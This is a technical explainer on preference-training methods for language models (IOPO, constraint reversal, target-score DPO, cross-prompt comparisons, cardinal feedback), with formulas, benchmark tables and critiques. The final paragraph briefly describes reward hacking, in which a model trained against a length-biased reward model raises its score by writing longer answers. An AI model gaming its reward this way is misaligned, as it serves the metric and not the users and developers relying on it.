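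If the training data include both comparisons, each response is chosen once and rejected once, so its length, its tone and any patterns typical of the model that generated it predict the label with exactly 50% accuracy. A reward model that gives the longer response 2 extra points under every prompt has a total loss of 2.254 on the two pairs. Scoring the two responses equally gives a total loss of 1.386, the lowest the reward model can reach without using the prompt.

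The second prompt could also be on an unrelated topic, and developers use such prompts to train reward models. But a model can detect an off-topic response without checking details such as the number of sentences.

### Input-output preference optimisation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *IOPO* (input-output preference optimisation) to train models on instructions with several constraints.

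The researchers started with simple instructions from open datasets and had Qwen2 72B add constraints of 26 kinds, such as word limits, a required tone or output in JSON. The same model answered each instruction and rated its own answer, and they kept only answers with a perfect score of 10. This produced 119,345 training prompts with an average of 4.36 constraints each.

Each prompt served as x₁ and its answer as y₁. Qwen2 72B then turned x₁ into a new prompt, x₂, by changing the constraints so that y₁ would no longer comply. It was randomly assigned to add, delete or revise constraints. The model wrote an answer y₂ to x₂, and the researchers again kept only answers with a perfect score. Finally, the model checked whether the four combinations of prompt and response made sense.

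The matched group contains (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the mismatched group contains (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). IOPO adds up the rewards in each group and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the totals:

P(matched beats mismatched) = σ( r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) ).

For the toy table in the first section, the difference is 5 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 5, which gives a probability of 0.993.

To turn this into a loss for the language model, write h(x, y) for the implicit reward, β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The loss for one set of two prompts and two responses is

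−log σ( h(x₁, y₁) + h(x₂, y₂) − h(x₁, y₂) − h(x₂, y₁) ).

Zhang and colleagues write the same expression as the average of two parts:

Π₁ = 2h(x₁, y₁) − h(x₁, y₂) − h(x₂, y₁)

Π₂ = 2h(x₂, y₂) − h(x₂, y₁) − h(x₁, y₂).

If the toy scores were implicit rewards, Π₁ would be 6 and Π₂ would be 4, and their average is again 5.

### When the normalising term cancels

In DPO, r(x, y) = h(x, y) + β log Z(x). Each prompt appears once in each group, so the Z(x) terms cancel, and substituting this reward into the group probability gives exactly the paper's loss.

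Comparing one response under two prompts is different:

r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₁) = h(x₁, y₁) − h(x₂, y₁) + β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂).

The last two terms remain, and they can matter when one prompt is harder than the other. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response has a reward of 1 if it satisfies the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Half of the reference model's responses to x₁ satisfy it, but only one in a hundred responses to x₂ does. Then β log Z(x₁) is about 0.93 and β log Z(x₂) is about 0.54. A response that satisfies both prompts has a true reward of 1 under each, but in the optimal model its implicit reward is about 0.07 under x₁ and 0.46 under x₂. Relative to the reference model, the optimal model roughly doubles the response's probability under x₁ and multiplies it by about 100 under x₂. Comparing the implicit rewards without accounting for Z(x) would wrongly suggest that the response suits the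 harder prompt better.

Two other formulas in the paper leave out this term. One is an ablation that trains on h(x₁, y₁) − h(x₂, y₁) and, separately, on the same comparison for y₂. The other is a memory-saving version that keeps only Π₁, where x₁ appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) is left over. Neither formula follows from the reward model unless Z(x₁) and Z(x₂) are equal, although both still train the model to connect a response with its own prompt. The memory-saving version beat DPO by 2.03 points on average and was only 0.48 points below full IOPO, so leaving out the term seems to have done little harm on these data, possibly because x₁ and x₂ differed in only a few constraints.

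The same problem occurs in models that take images as well as text. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that earlier methods compared one response under an original and an altered image, and dropped Z as if it cancelled. They find a second, similar image, write a correct response for it, and compare both responses under each image, so that each comparison has a single input and Z cancels. Z can also be estimated. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that a method that learns from single responses has to learn Z explicitly.

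Cancellation also means that the IOPO loss does not change if all four implicit rewards fall by the same amount, so the model could make both correct answers less likely while still ranking them correctly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this weakness in ordinary DPO, where the lost probability can move to responses that never appeared in the training data.

### What IOPO gained

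Zhang and colleagues trained two models and tested them on four instruction-following benchmarks, which give eight scores in total. The table shows the average of all eight and, separately, the strict score on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check.

| Training | Qwen2 7B, average | Qwen2 7B, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
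| None (starting model) | 58.5 | 51.6 | 61.3 | 74.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.7 | 52.3 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| DPO | 63.9 | 52.7 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| IOPO data, two responses under one prompt | 65.2 | 56.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| IOPO data, one response under two prompts | 64.6 | 55.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 59.9 | 72.0 | 78.2 |

DPO was the strongest of the standard methods on average, ahead of PPO, ORPO and SimPO. IOPO beat DPO by 2.8 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. Its lead was largest on IFEval, at about 7 points on the strict score, and was only 0.7 to 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks not drawn from the researchers' own data. IOPO needed twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO.

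However, plain DPO used different data. Its rejected responses came from the contrasting-instructions method, in which Qwen2 72B was asked to write a worse answer. The fourth row of the table is a fairer baseline because it applies the ordinary DPO loss to the same prompts and responses as IOPO. Changing the data alone gained 1.3 points over plain DPO on Qwen and 1.1 on Llama, so nearly half of IOPO's advantage came from the data.

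The other 1.5 and 1.4 points came from the way IOPO combines the comparisons. Its four-way difference is just the sum of two ordinary margins, one under each prompt, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's learning of "input preferences". IOPO applies the logistic function once to this sum, whereas DPO applies it to each margin separately. If the margin is 6 under x₁ and −1 under x₂, the IOPO loss is only 0.007, so training hardly corrects the wrong ranking under x₂. DPO's loss on the x₂ pair alone is 1.313.

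This tolerance can help when a response fits both prompts, which is likely given how the data was constructed. If x₂ adds a constraint to x₁, a response y₂ that satisfies x₂ also satisfies x₁, but an ordinary pair under x₁ would mark it as rejected. If x₂ deletes a constraint instead, y₁ also satisfies x₂ and would be wrongly rejected under that prompt. Only a revision can easily make each response fail under the other prompt. The three operations were equally likely, so as many as two-thirds of the sets may have had this problem before the final check.

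The label is still correct for these sets in the joint loss. If the true margin is 0 under one prompt and 3 under the other, the matched group should win by 3. This could explain why IOPO did better than separate pairs, although the paper does not test it. A developer who prefers ordinary pairs can have a judge check y₂ against x₁ and y₁ against x₂, and drop any pair whose rejected response meets all the constraints.

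### Reversing the constraints that a response failed

IOPO needs two responses that each follow their prompt perfectly, and such responses become rarer as prompts include more constraints. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) start with imperfect responses and rewrite the prompt to suit them.

Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and another satisfies D, E and F. The first wins 4 to 3 if we count constraints, but the pair also teaches the model to prefer breaking E and F. Replacing E and F with their opposites fixes this. For example, "use fewer than 200 words" becomes "use at least 200 words". The first response then satisfies all six constraints, and the second satisfies only D.

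Reversing A, B and C in the original prompt does the same for the second response. This gives two prompts and two responses with opposite preferences, as in IOPO, without requiring new responses. Each comparison also stays within one prompt, so Z(x) cancels without a four-way loss.

Huang and colleagues add a required margin to the DPO loss:

−log σ( h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r) − γg ),

where g is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ and γ is 0.05. In the example, g is 5, so the required margin is 0.25.

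The training data came from conversations of up to five turns. Each conversation had a system prompt based on a description of a real chatbot, with constraints such as refusing questions outside its subject. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response followed each constraint. Directly sampling five responses per turn from Llama 3.1 8B produced a chosen response that satisfied every constraint for 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, but only 23% of those with more.

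The table shows average scores on SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps following its system prompt over five turns, and Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns.

| Model | SysBench, start | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, reversed | Multi-IF, start | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
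| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

Reversal helped all four models on both benchmarks, by 1.1 to 7.2 points over DPO. It also creates more pairs from the same responses, but the extra pairs do not explain the gain. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, the smaller Llama model scored 66.2 on SysBench with reversal and 62.5 with DPO, and increasing DPO's data to 20,000 pairs made no difference. The required margin accounts for some of the improvement. Without it, reversal scored 65.5 with the full data.

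Huang and colleagues found errors when they inspected 500 reversed constraints, although they call their pairs noise-free. They rated 85.2% of the reversals perfect, 4.0% acceptable and 8.4% wrong. The remaining 2.4% of constraints had no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls." A typical mistake was to change "must end with an exclamation mark" to "must end with a period". A response that ends with a question mark violates both, so it is not a perfect answer to the new prompt. If wrong reversals are independent, a prompt with three reversed constraints has a 23% chance of containing at least one. GPT-4o-mini's errors in judging the original constraints add to this noise.

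Some reversals are also unnatural. A requirement to encourage users who mention failed attempts became a requirement to criticise them, when the correct opposite was not to encourage them. Another reversal required the chatbot to be vague so that users would not understand its rating criteria. Few real users or developers would ask for these things, but the model learns to comply with them.

Reversal also can't teach a constraint that none of the sampled responses satisfies. Every response then gets the same reversed constraint and satisfies it, so no pair contains a difference to learn from. The developer still needs a stronger model to write a response that satisfies the original constraint, as IOPO does.

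### Writing a target score into the prompt

A rewritten prompt can also specify a level of quality. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such prompts to get two comparisons from every scored preference pair.

They are concerned that DPO ignores the scores. If a judge gives the chosen response 9 and the rejected one 8, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one, even though it is nearly as good. If the scores are 2 and 1, DPO reinforces a bad response just because the other was worse.

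The method adds a line to the system prompt that asks for a response with a given score from 1 to 10. For a target g and a response with score s, the reward is

−(g − s)².

With a target of 9, the response that scored 9 gets a reward of 0 and the one that scored 8 gets −1, so the higher-scoring response is chosen as usual. With a target of 8, the rewards swap and the originally rejected response is chosen. The target score is part of the prompt, so both comparisons are ordinary DPO pairs and Z(x) cancels in each. When people use the trained model, the system prompt always sets the target to 10.

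Zhang and colleagues applied this to UltraFeedback, using its GPT-4 scores. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent. SPPO is a version of Gemma 2 9B that had already gone through preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | DPO with target scores | Answer length compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 | +38% |
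| Qwen2 7B | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | no change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | −2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | +28% |
| SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 | +65% |

The gains over DPO range from 2.5 to 9.7 points. Three of the models wrote much longer answers, and the correction for length may not completely remove that advantage. Qwen's result is the most convincing because Qwen had the largest gain and its answers stayed the same length.

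Some of Qwen's gain comes from requesting a high score in the prompt when the model is used. The model trained with ordinary DPO rose from 21.5 to 24.4 when a target score of 10 was added to its system prompt, although it had never seen target scores in training. The model trained with target scores fell from 31.2 to 28.7 when the target was lowered to 8, and to 25.6 when it was lowered to 6. It had therefore learned what the scores mean, but even with a target of 6 it scored higher than the ordinary DPO model did with a target of 10.

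Doubling the number of pairs does not explain all of the improvement either. When the researchers relabelled only half of UltraFeedback and discarded the rest, Qwen still scored 29.6, but Gemma scored only 53.1 and lost most of its gain.

The contribution of the reversed comparisons is less clear. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, the researchers sampled new responses and scored them with two reward models. With the smaller one, PairRM, ordinary DPO reached 41.8. Adding the chosen response's score to the prompt raised this to 44.7, and also adding the reversed pairs raised it to 48.2. With the stronger ArmoRM, adding only the chosen response's score raised the result from 42.3 to 48.7. Reversed pairs may therefore matter most when the scorer is unreliable and the rejected response is often good.

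The method can work without a judge's scores. For Qwen, the researchers first ran ordinary DPO and then used its implicit rewards as target scores, which gave a win rate of 32.6. This is surprising because implicit rewards have a different zero point for each prompt, so the same target can stand for different levels of quality. Apparently, even a rough measure of response quality on an inconsistent scale helps training.

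### Qualities that a changed prompt does not teach

A four-way comparison also cancels out the qualities that people want under any prompt. Both explanations of the blue sky could be badly written or give the wrong cause, and each would still fit its own prompt better than the other does. IOPO therefore teaches a model to match its response to the prompt, but developers need ordinary pairs to teach clarity and accuracy. Target scores partly avoid this problem because a judge's score can also reflect clarity and accuracy.

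Prompt changes also work best for constraints that a response clearly passes or fails. Changing "three sentences" to "one sentence" reverses the preference, but changing "be tactful" to "be very tactful" probably does not. The benchmarks for IOPO and constraint reversal mostly measure compliance with explicit instructions, and there is little evidence of gains on other tasks. After training with reversed constraints, the smaller Llama model's score went from 87.5 to 88.1 on school mathematics and from 68.3 to 68.2 on programming.

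The evidence on newer models is limited. IOPO was tested on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Constraint reversal also found gains on Qwen 2.5 and on models with about 70 billion parameters, but all of these models date from 2024. Both methods come from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Huang and colleagues criticise IOPO for needing perfect responses and a complicated rewriting process, but they did not test it, so their results don't show which method works better.

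## Comparing answers to different prompts

Changing the prompt while keeping the same two responses shows how well each response fits, but not how good one prompt's answers are compared with another's. To compare answers across prompts, a judge can take two prompt-response pairs with nothing in common, such as an answer about a dog and an answer to a request for a recipe, and pick the answer that serves its own prompt better. Since the pairs share no prompt or response that would cancel out of the comparison, the label can show which of two losing responses is worse. But it can also mislead a reward model, since an answer may win only because its prompt was easier.

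Ten thousand prompts with two responses each give 10,000 within-prompt comparisons and almost 200 million cross-prompt ones. Cross-prompt comparisons are possible even with a single response per prompt, which Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, consider useful for languages in which responses are hard to collect.

### Whether judges can make the comparison

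Bansal and colleagues collected labels of both kinds to train a variant of DPO. They used Reddit posts with summaries and single questions to an assistant from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For the cross-prompt comparisons, they randomly picked one of the two responses to each prompt and paired it with a response to another prompt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,000 comparisons and could answer "equal". ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) made about 50,000. It received each comparison in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Both totals include ordinary within-prompt comparisons.

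| Data | Comparison | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and ChatGPT | ChatGPT comparisons without a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Within prompts | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Summaries | Across prompts | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Assistant answers | Within prompts | 70.1% | 72% | 73% |
| Assistant answers | Across prompts | 68.8% | 71% | 66% |

For assistant answers, people agreed with each other almost as often across prompts as within them. For summaries, they agreed 7 points less often across prompts. If each row is based on about 500 human comparisons, a difference of 1 point is well within sampling error, but one of 7 points probably isn't. The cross-prompt average is 65.4%, although the paper's text gives it as 68%.

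One of the paper's examples shows what the new labels can add. A user asks why their dog keeps scratching when it has no fleas. Response A suggests a visit to the vet, and response B guesses that the dog has dry skin and needs a bath. The annotator preferred A, even though A also names fleas as the most likely cause. Another user asks for a chili recipe. Response C asks what kind of chili the user wants, while response D says it has no cooking experience, and the annotator preferred C. Within-prompt labels therefore mark both B and D as rejected. Asked to compare B and D, the annotator chose B because it at least answers the user's question.

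Annotators often preferred one response to another even when both had the same within-prompt label. When comparing two winners or two losers, they chose one in 71% of cases and called the other 29% ties.

A response that had won under its own prompt beat one that had lost under another prompt in about 52% of comparisons, tied in 28% and lost in 19%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if each response had a fixed score. For example, if one prompt has answers worth 8 and 7 and another has answers worth 3 and 2, the loser under the first prompt beats the winner under the second.

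Even if the prompts made no difference and nobody made mistakes, the winner under one prompt would sometimes lose to the loser under another. With four responses of random quality, two under each prompt, this happens only when both responses under the winner's prompt rank below both of the others, which has a one in six chance. The winner should therefore win 83% of the time. The observed figure, excluding ties, is about 73%, and ordinary labelling errors could account for some of the difference.

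### Two meanings of "better"

Bansal and colleagues warn that some comparisons may not make sense. They give the example of a request for help with cooking fried rice and a request for help with stealing a neighbour's wifi. A clear recipe and a polite refusal may each be the best possible answer to its prompt, but only the recipe gives the user what they asked for. Annotators might favour helpful answers over harmful ones, or the reverse, regardless of each answer's quality. They suggest comparing answers only when the prompts are reasonably similar.

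The same ambiguity can arise without any harmful request. A partial solution to a very hard mathematics problem may be more impressive than the correct spelling of a common word, but the spelling is a complete answer. An annotator could judge how useful each answer is, how well it was done, or how close it comes to the best answer its prompt allows. ChatGPT's instructions listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but included no guidance on how to allow for prompts of different difficulty. A developer who wants consistent labels has to choose one meaning of "better" and state it.

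### Why a reward model can use these labels

In the classical Bradley-Terry model, each competitor has its own score, and estimating N scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Preference data usually contain only N/2 comparisons for N prompt-response pairs, because each pair appears once. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton explain that training can still work because a reward model predicts scores from features instead of estimating each score separately. A sports analyst might similarly predict the strength of a new team from its players and budget.

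The features here come from an embedding Ψ(x, y) of the prompt and the response together. The model learns one function r of this embedding, and the chance that the first pair wins is

σ( r(Ψ(x₁, y₁)) − r(Ψ(x₂, y₂)) ).

The formula works whether or not x₁ and x₂ are the same. A simple case shows what changes when they differ. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a prompt feature u, a response feature v and a measure of fit m:

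r(x, y) = w₁u(x) + w₂v(y) + w₃m(x, y).

The margin between two responses contains the term w₁[u(x₁) − u(x₂)], where x₁ and x₂ are their prompts. This term is zero when both responses answer the same prompt, so only labels that compare answers to different prompts can determine w₁.

Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a suitable neural network learns the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that few comparisons are almost certain to go one way. The guarantee holds on average over comparisons like those in the training data, so if a network is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the guarantee doesn't cover its reward differences between answers to different prompts.

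### Wider gaps and more accurate labels

Sun, Shen and Ton also argue that cross-prompt labels are more accurate. They assume that the chance of a correct label depends only on the gap d between the two answers' true rewards, and rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap widens. In their main example, this chance is σ(kd), where k measures the annotator's skill. With k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry probability, which is 55% at a gap of 0.2 and 95% at a gap of 3.

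If the difference between the two rewards is normally distributed with mean zero, average accuracy depends on the variance of that difference. The rewards in the table are scaled so that k = 1.

| Variance of the reward difference | Average label accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

(The paper attaches these percentages to the variance of a single response's reward. By its own derivation the difference between two responses has twice that variance, and the percentages fit the variance of the difference.)

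Two random responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward than two responses to the same prompt, because the prompts' average rewards differ as well. Theorem 11 in the paper turns this into a general claim: on average, randomly chosen cross-prompt comparisons receive labels at least as accurate as within-prompt ones. It assumes that

- the rewards of responses to each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, which has the same shape for every prompt but may have a different centre and width;
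- annotators' accuracy is a smooth, rising function of the gap, with diminishing returns;
- the same accuracy function holds within and across prompts.

The proof has two steps. First, moving the centre of a symmetric, single-peaked distribution away from zero makes large gaps more common, so a difference between two prompts' average rewards can only raise accuracy. Second, if the rewards under two prompts have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the within-prompt differences have standard deviations √2·s₁ and √2·s₂, and the cross-prompt difference has √(s₁² + s₂²). Accuracy has diminishing returns as the standard deviation grows, so the average accuracy within the two prompts is at most the accuracy at the average of √2·s₁ and √2·s₂, which is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This average is never larger than the cross-prompt standard deviation, √(s₁² + s₂²).

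The proof's second step assumes that the difference between two rewards has a distribution of the same shape as each reward's. This is true of normal distributions but not of every symmetric distribution with one peak, so the proof is reliable only for normal distributions. The theorem also covers only random responses. If a developer pairs the best of many samples with the worst, the reward gap within a prompt may already be wider than most gaps across prompts.

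The assumption about annotators is harder to accept. Under the σ(kd) model, two annotators who err independently would agree 59% of the time when the variance is 1 and 70% when it is 4. The model therefore predicts more agreement on cross-prompt comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found slightly less, although the option to answer "equal" complicates the comparison with the prediction. Either the prompts in their data differed little in average reward, or people are worse at comparing answers to different prompts.

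Labels become more accurate as the reward gap between two answers widens, but they become more informative only up to a point. When the gap is very large, the winner is almost certain in advance, so the label adds little information about the gap's size. For a reward with one unknown weight, the precision gained from a comparison is proportional to d²p(1 − p), where d is the gap and p = σ(d) is the chance of a correct label. This is 0.20 at a gap of 1, reaches a maximum of 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5, where more than 99% of labels are correct. Sun, Shen and Ton reach a similar conclusion elsewhere in the same paper. Their error bound for reward differences grows when one side is almost certain to win, and they recommend comparing pairs that are fairly close in reward.

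### When the prompts cause the difference

A more serious objection is that the accuracy of cross-prompt labels may come largely from differences between prompts rather than between responses. Suppose the responses contribute 1 to the variance of the reward difference and the prompts contribute 3. Moving from within-prompt to cross-prompt comparisons raises the total variance from 1 to 4 and label accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%, but three quarters of the variance now comes from the prompts. Knowing that one prompt draws higher scores than another doesn't help a model choose between two responses to the same prompt.

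| Comparison | Label matches the order of the two total rewards | Label matches the order of the two response parts |
|---|---|---|
| Within prompts | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Across prompts | 77.8% | about 62% |

The second column shows the gain implied by the theorem, but the last column shows a loss. When the goal is to choose a response, the difference between the prompts acts as noise.

A reward model can correct for some of this noise because it takes the prompt as input. To learn the weight of a response feature equally well, it would need about 1.1 times as many cross-prompt labels as within-prompt labels if it could predict exactly how much each prompt adds to the reward, and about 1.8 times as many if it could not predict this at all. In this simple model, cross-prompt labels are therefore always somewhat worse for choosing among responses to one prompt.

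### Testing the objection

The experiments by Sun, Shen and Ton are a fair test of this because they measured that kind of choice. The six language models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, with about 42,000 training prompts in each.

A simulated annotator provided all the labels, using "true" rewards from open reward models. It chose the better pair with probability σ(kd), usually with k = 1. The researchers trained small reward models on up to 40,000 of these labels. To test them, a language model generated 500 responses to each of about 2,300 new prompts per dataset, and the trained reward model picked one response per prompt. The researchers measured how much the true reward of these picks exceeded that of the language model's ordinary responses. Errors in comparing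 one prompt with another could not affect this result, because the reward model chose only among responses to the same prompt.

In the main comparison, with 40,000 labels of either kind, cross-prompt labels produced better picks than within-prompt labels. Many of the study's more than 12,000 runs compare loss functions or vary the amount and quality of the labels, so the total isn't a measure of the evidence for cross-prompt comparisons. The results appear only as charts, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely.

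Two further conditions help explain the gain. For both, the researchers scored ten responses to each prompt with the true reward. They kept the two middle-ranked responses for the "similar" condition and the best and worst for the "diversified" condition. With similar responses, within-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels improved the picks substantially. With diversified responses, the advantage of cross-prompt labels shrank, but they did no obvious harm.

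The result for similar responses is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The setup suggests that the cross-prompt pairs came from the same middling responses. If so, most of the differences in reward must have been differences between prompts, yet training on these pairs helped the reward models choose between responses to a single prompt.

A likely reason is that a prompt's average reward depends on both the prompt and what the language model tends to write in reply. For example, the model might happen to comply in both responses to one request for dangerous instructions and refuse in both responses to another. The reward model can then learn whether to prefer refusals by comparing responses across the two requests, but not by comparing responses to the same request. When it later chooses among 500 responses to one such request, some will probably comply and others refuse,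 so it can apply what it learned.

Some of the variance between prompts comes from the response part of the reward and the fit, although the objection assigns all of it to the prompt part, a(x). The reward model can use that share, whose size depends on the data. A cleaner test would draw one random constant per prompt and add it to all the true rewards under that prompt before simulating the labels. Within-prompt labels would stay the same, so any decline in the results for cross-prompt labels would measure the harm done by differences that come from the prompt alone.

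The simulation also favours cross-prompt labels because its annotator is as skilled at comparing answers to different prompts as answers to the same prompt, even when the prompts are as unrelated as fried rice and stolen wifi. The simulated annotator compares answers across prompts using a reward model's scores. If that model was trained on ordinary preference pairs, its training labels never determined how scores under different prompts should compare.

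Sun, Shen and Ton argue that similar responses are a common problem in practice, because the average reward gap between two randomly sampled responses was close to the gap in their similar condition. The two gaps can only be roughly close, because for independent samples from any distribution, the middle two of ten differ on average by less than half as much as two random ones. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected gaps are 0.25 standard deviations for the middle two, 1.13 for a random pair, and 3.08 for the best and worst. Developers who already pair the best of many samples with the worst are closer to the diversified condition and have less to gain.

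### Trade-offs between prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. This is correct for picking one response out of 500. But training produces a single model that has to answer every prompt, and a change that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another, so the sizes of the gains and losses matter too.

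Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement of 100 points. Model B gives slightly more polished answers on the other two, an improvement of 0.2 points each. Model A is far better overall, but model B wins two of the three comparisons because an ordinal label records only which response won, not by how much.

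Their theorem, published in August 2025, states that no training method that uses only such labels can always select the best available model, however many labels it has. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to x₁, and model 2 gives the better answer to x₂. Two developers could agree on which answer is better under each prompt but value the improvements differently. For the first, the improvement on x₁ is worth 10 points and the one on x₂ is worth 1, so model 1 is best. For the second, the values are reversed, so model 2 is best. Both developers would produce the same preference dataset, so any method that depends only on the dataset would select the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

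Whitfill and Slocum call choices between responses to one prompt "prompt-level preferences". This term is easy to confuse with prompt-level signal, which comes from changing or comparing prompts. Their datasets lack that signal.

The theorem matters in practice mainly if training can't improve every answer at once. To test this, the researchers tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Trade-offs therefore occur, although a higher loss on a pair doesn't always mean a worse answer.

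The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose one over the other. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both improvements would get a large margin, because choice frequencies measure how sure people are, not how much they care. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, so they don't show these frequencies directly.

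Cross-prompt comparisons solve the problem only in part. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves every within-prompt label unchanged, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that it also leaves every preference between models unchanged. This supports the variance objection, since a cross-prompt label partly reflects the size of that constant. The trade-off depends on how the gap under one prompt compares with the gap under another.

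Sometimes the order of the answers shows which gap is larger. If the answers to x₁ are worth 10 and 0 and those to x₂ are worth 6 and 5, both answers to x₂ fall between the two answers to x₁, so the gap under x₁ must be larger. If both answers to x₂ were worth 10 points more, they would beat both answers to x₁. The gaps would be unchanged, but the order would no longer show which is larger.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

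Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal feedback, which records how much better one response is than another. They asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to receive the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments on prompts from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The labellers reported that naming a price added 6–10% to the time per comparison.

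Because some people name higher prices than others, the researchers divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. One pair about common data structures in programming had a high price of 6.34 on this scale, and its worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a price of 0.13 contained two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family". On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time, roughly as often as people do on ordinary preference labels.

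To train on the prices, the researchers replaced the DPO loss with a squared error. With h for the implicit reward and w for the price, the loss on a pair is

( h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r) − w )².

In cardinal DPO, both responses answer the same prompt, so the normalising term Z(x) cancels as usual. The method therefore gets information about trade-offs without comparing responses across prompts. Money provides the common scale, since the theory assumes it is worth the same to the labeller under each prompt.

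In the clearest experiment, the models in each pair differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 such cases, cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods' results differed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 91.7% right and DPO 33.3%. This is direct evidence that prices contain useful information about trade-offs. However, the same labellers supplied the prices and the final choice, and the researchers expanded this version of the experiment after a promising pilot with several versions, which may exaggerate the difference.

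The evidence from training a full language model is weaker. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO in a simulation that used exact reward gaps from a reward model, but real prices are much noisier than those gaps. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human prices and checked how often its implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
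|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that people cared about and worse on style, as intended. But guessing would score 50% on the first row, so neither model had learned much about which response people prefer. The results also depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01, cardinal DPO scored 65.0% on all pairs and DPO scored 50.0%. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, well below chance. Both models had very low win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's.

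Developers could try to get similar information without prices by showing a judge two improvements and asking which matters more. For example, they could ask whether correcting the medical advice is more important than fixing the spelling. The judge would then be comparing r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂) with r(x₂, y₃) − r(x₂, y₄), so any amount a prompt adds to the reward of all its responses cancels. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only choices between two responses to the same prompt. The judge would have to read four responses instead of two, but wouldn't need to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good refusal.

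## Training a reward model to judge a response by its prompt

A reward model may never learn to use the prompt, because it can often predict the labels from the responses alone. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out in *RRM* (2024) that if the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts tokens will be right 80% of the time. A language model trained against that reward model can raise its score just by writing longer answers.

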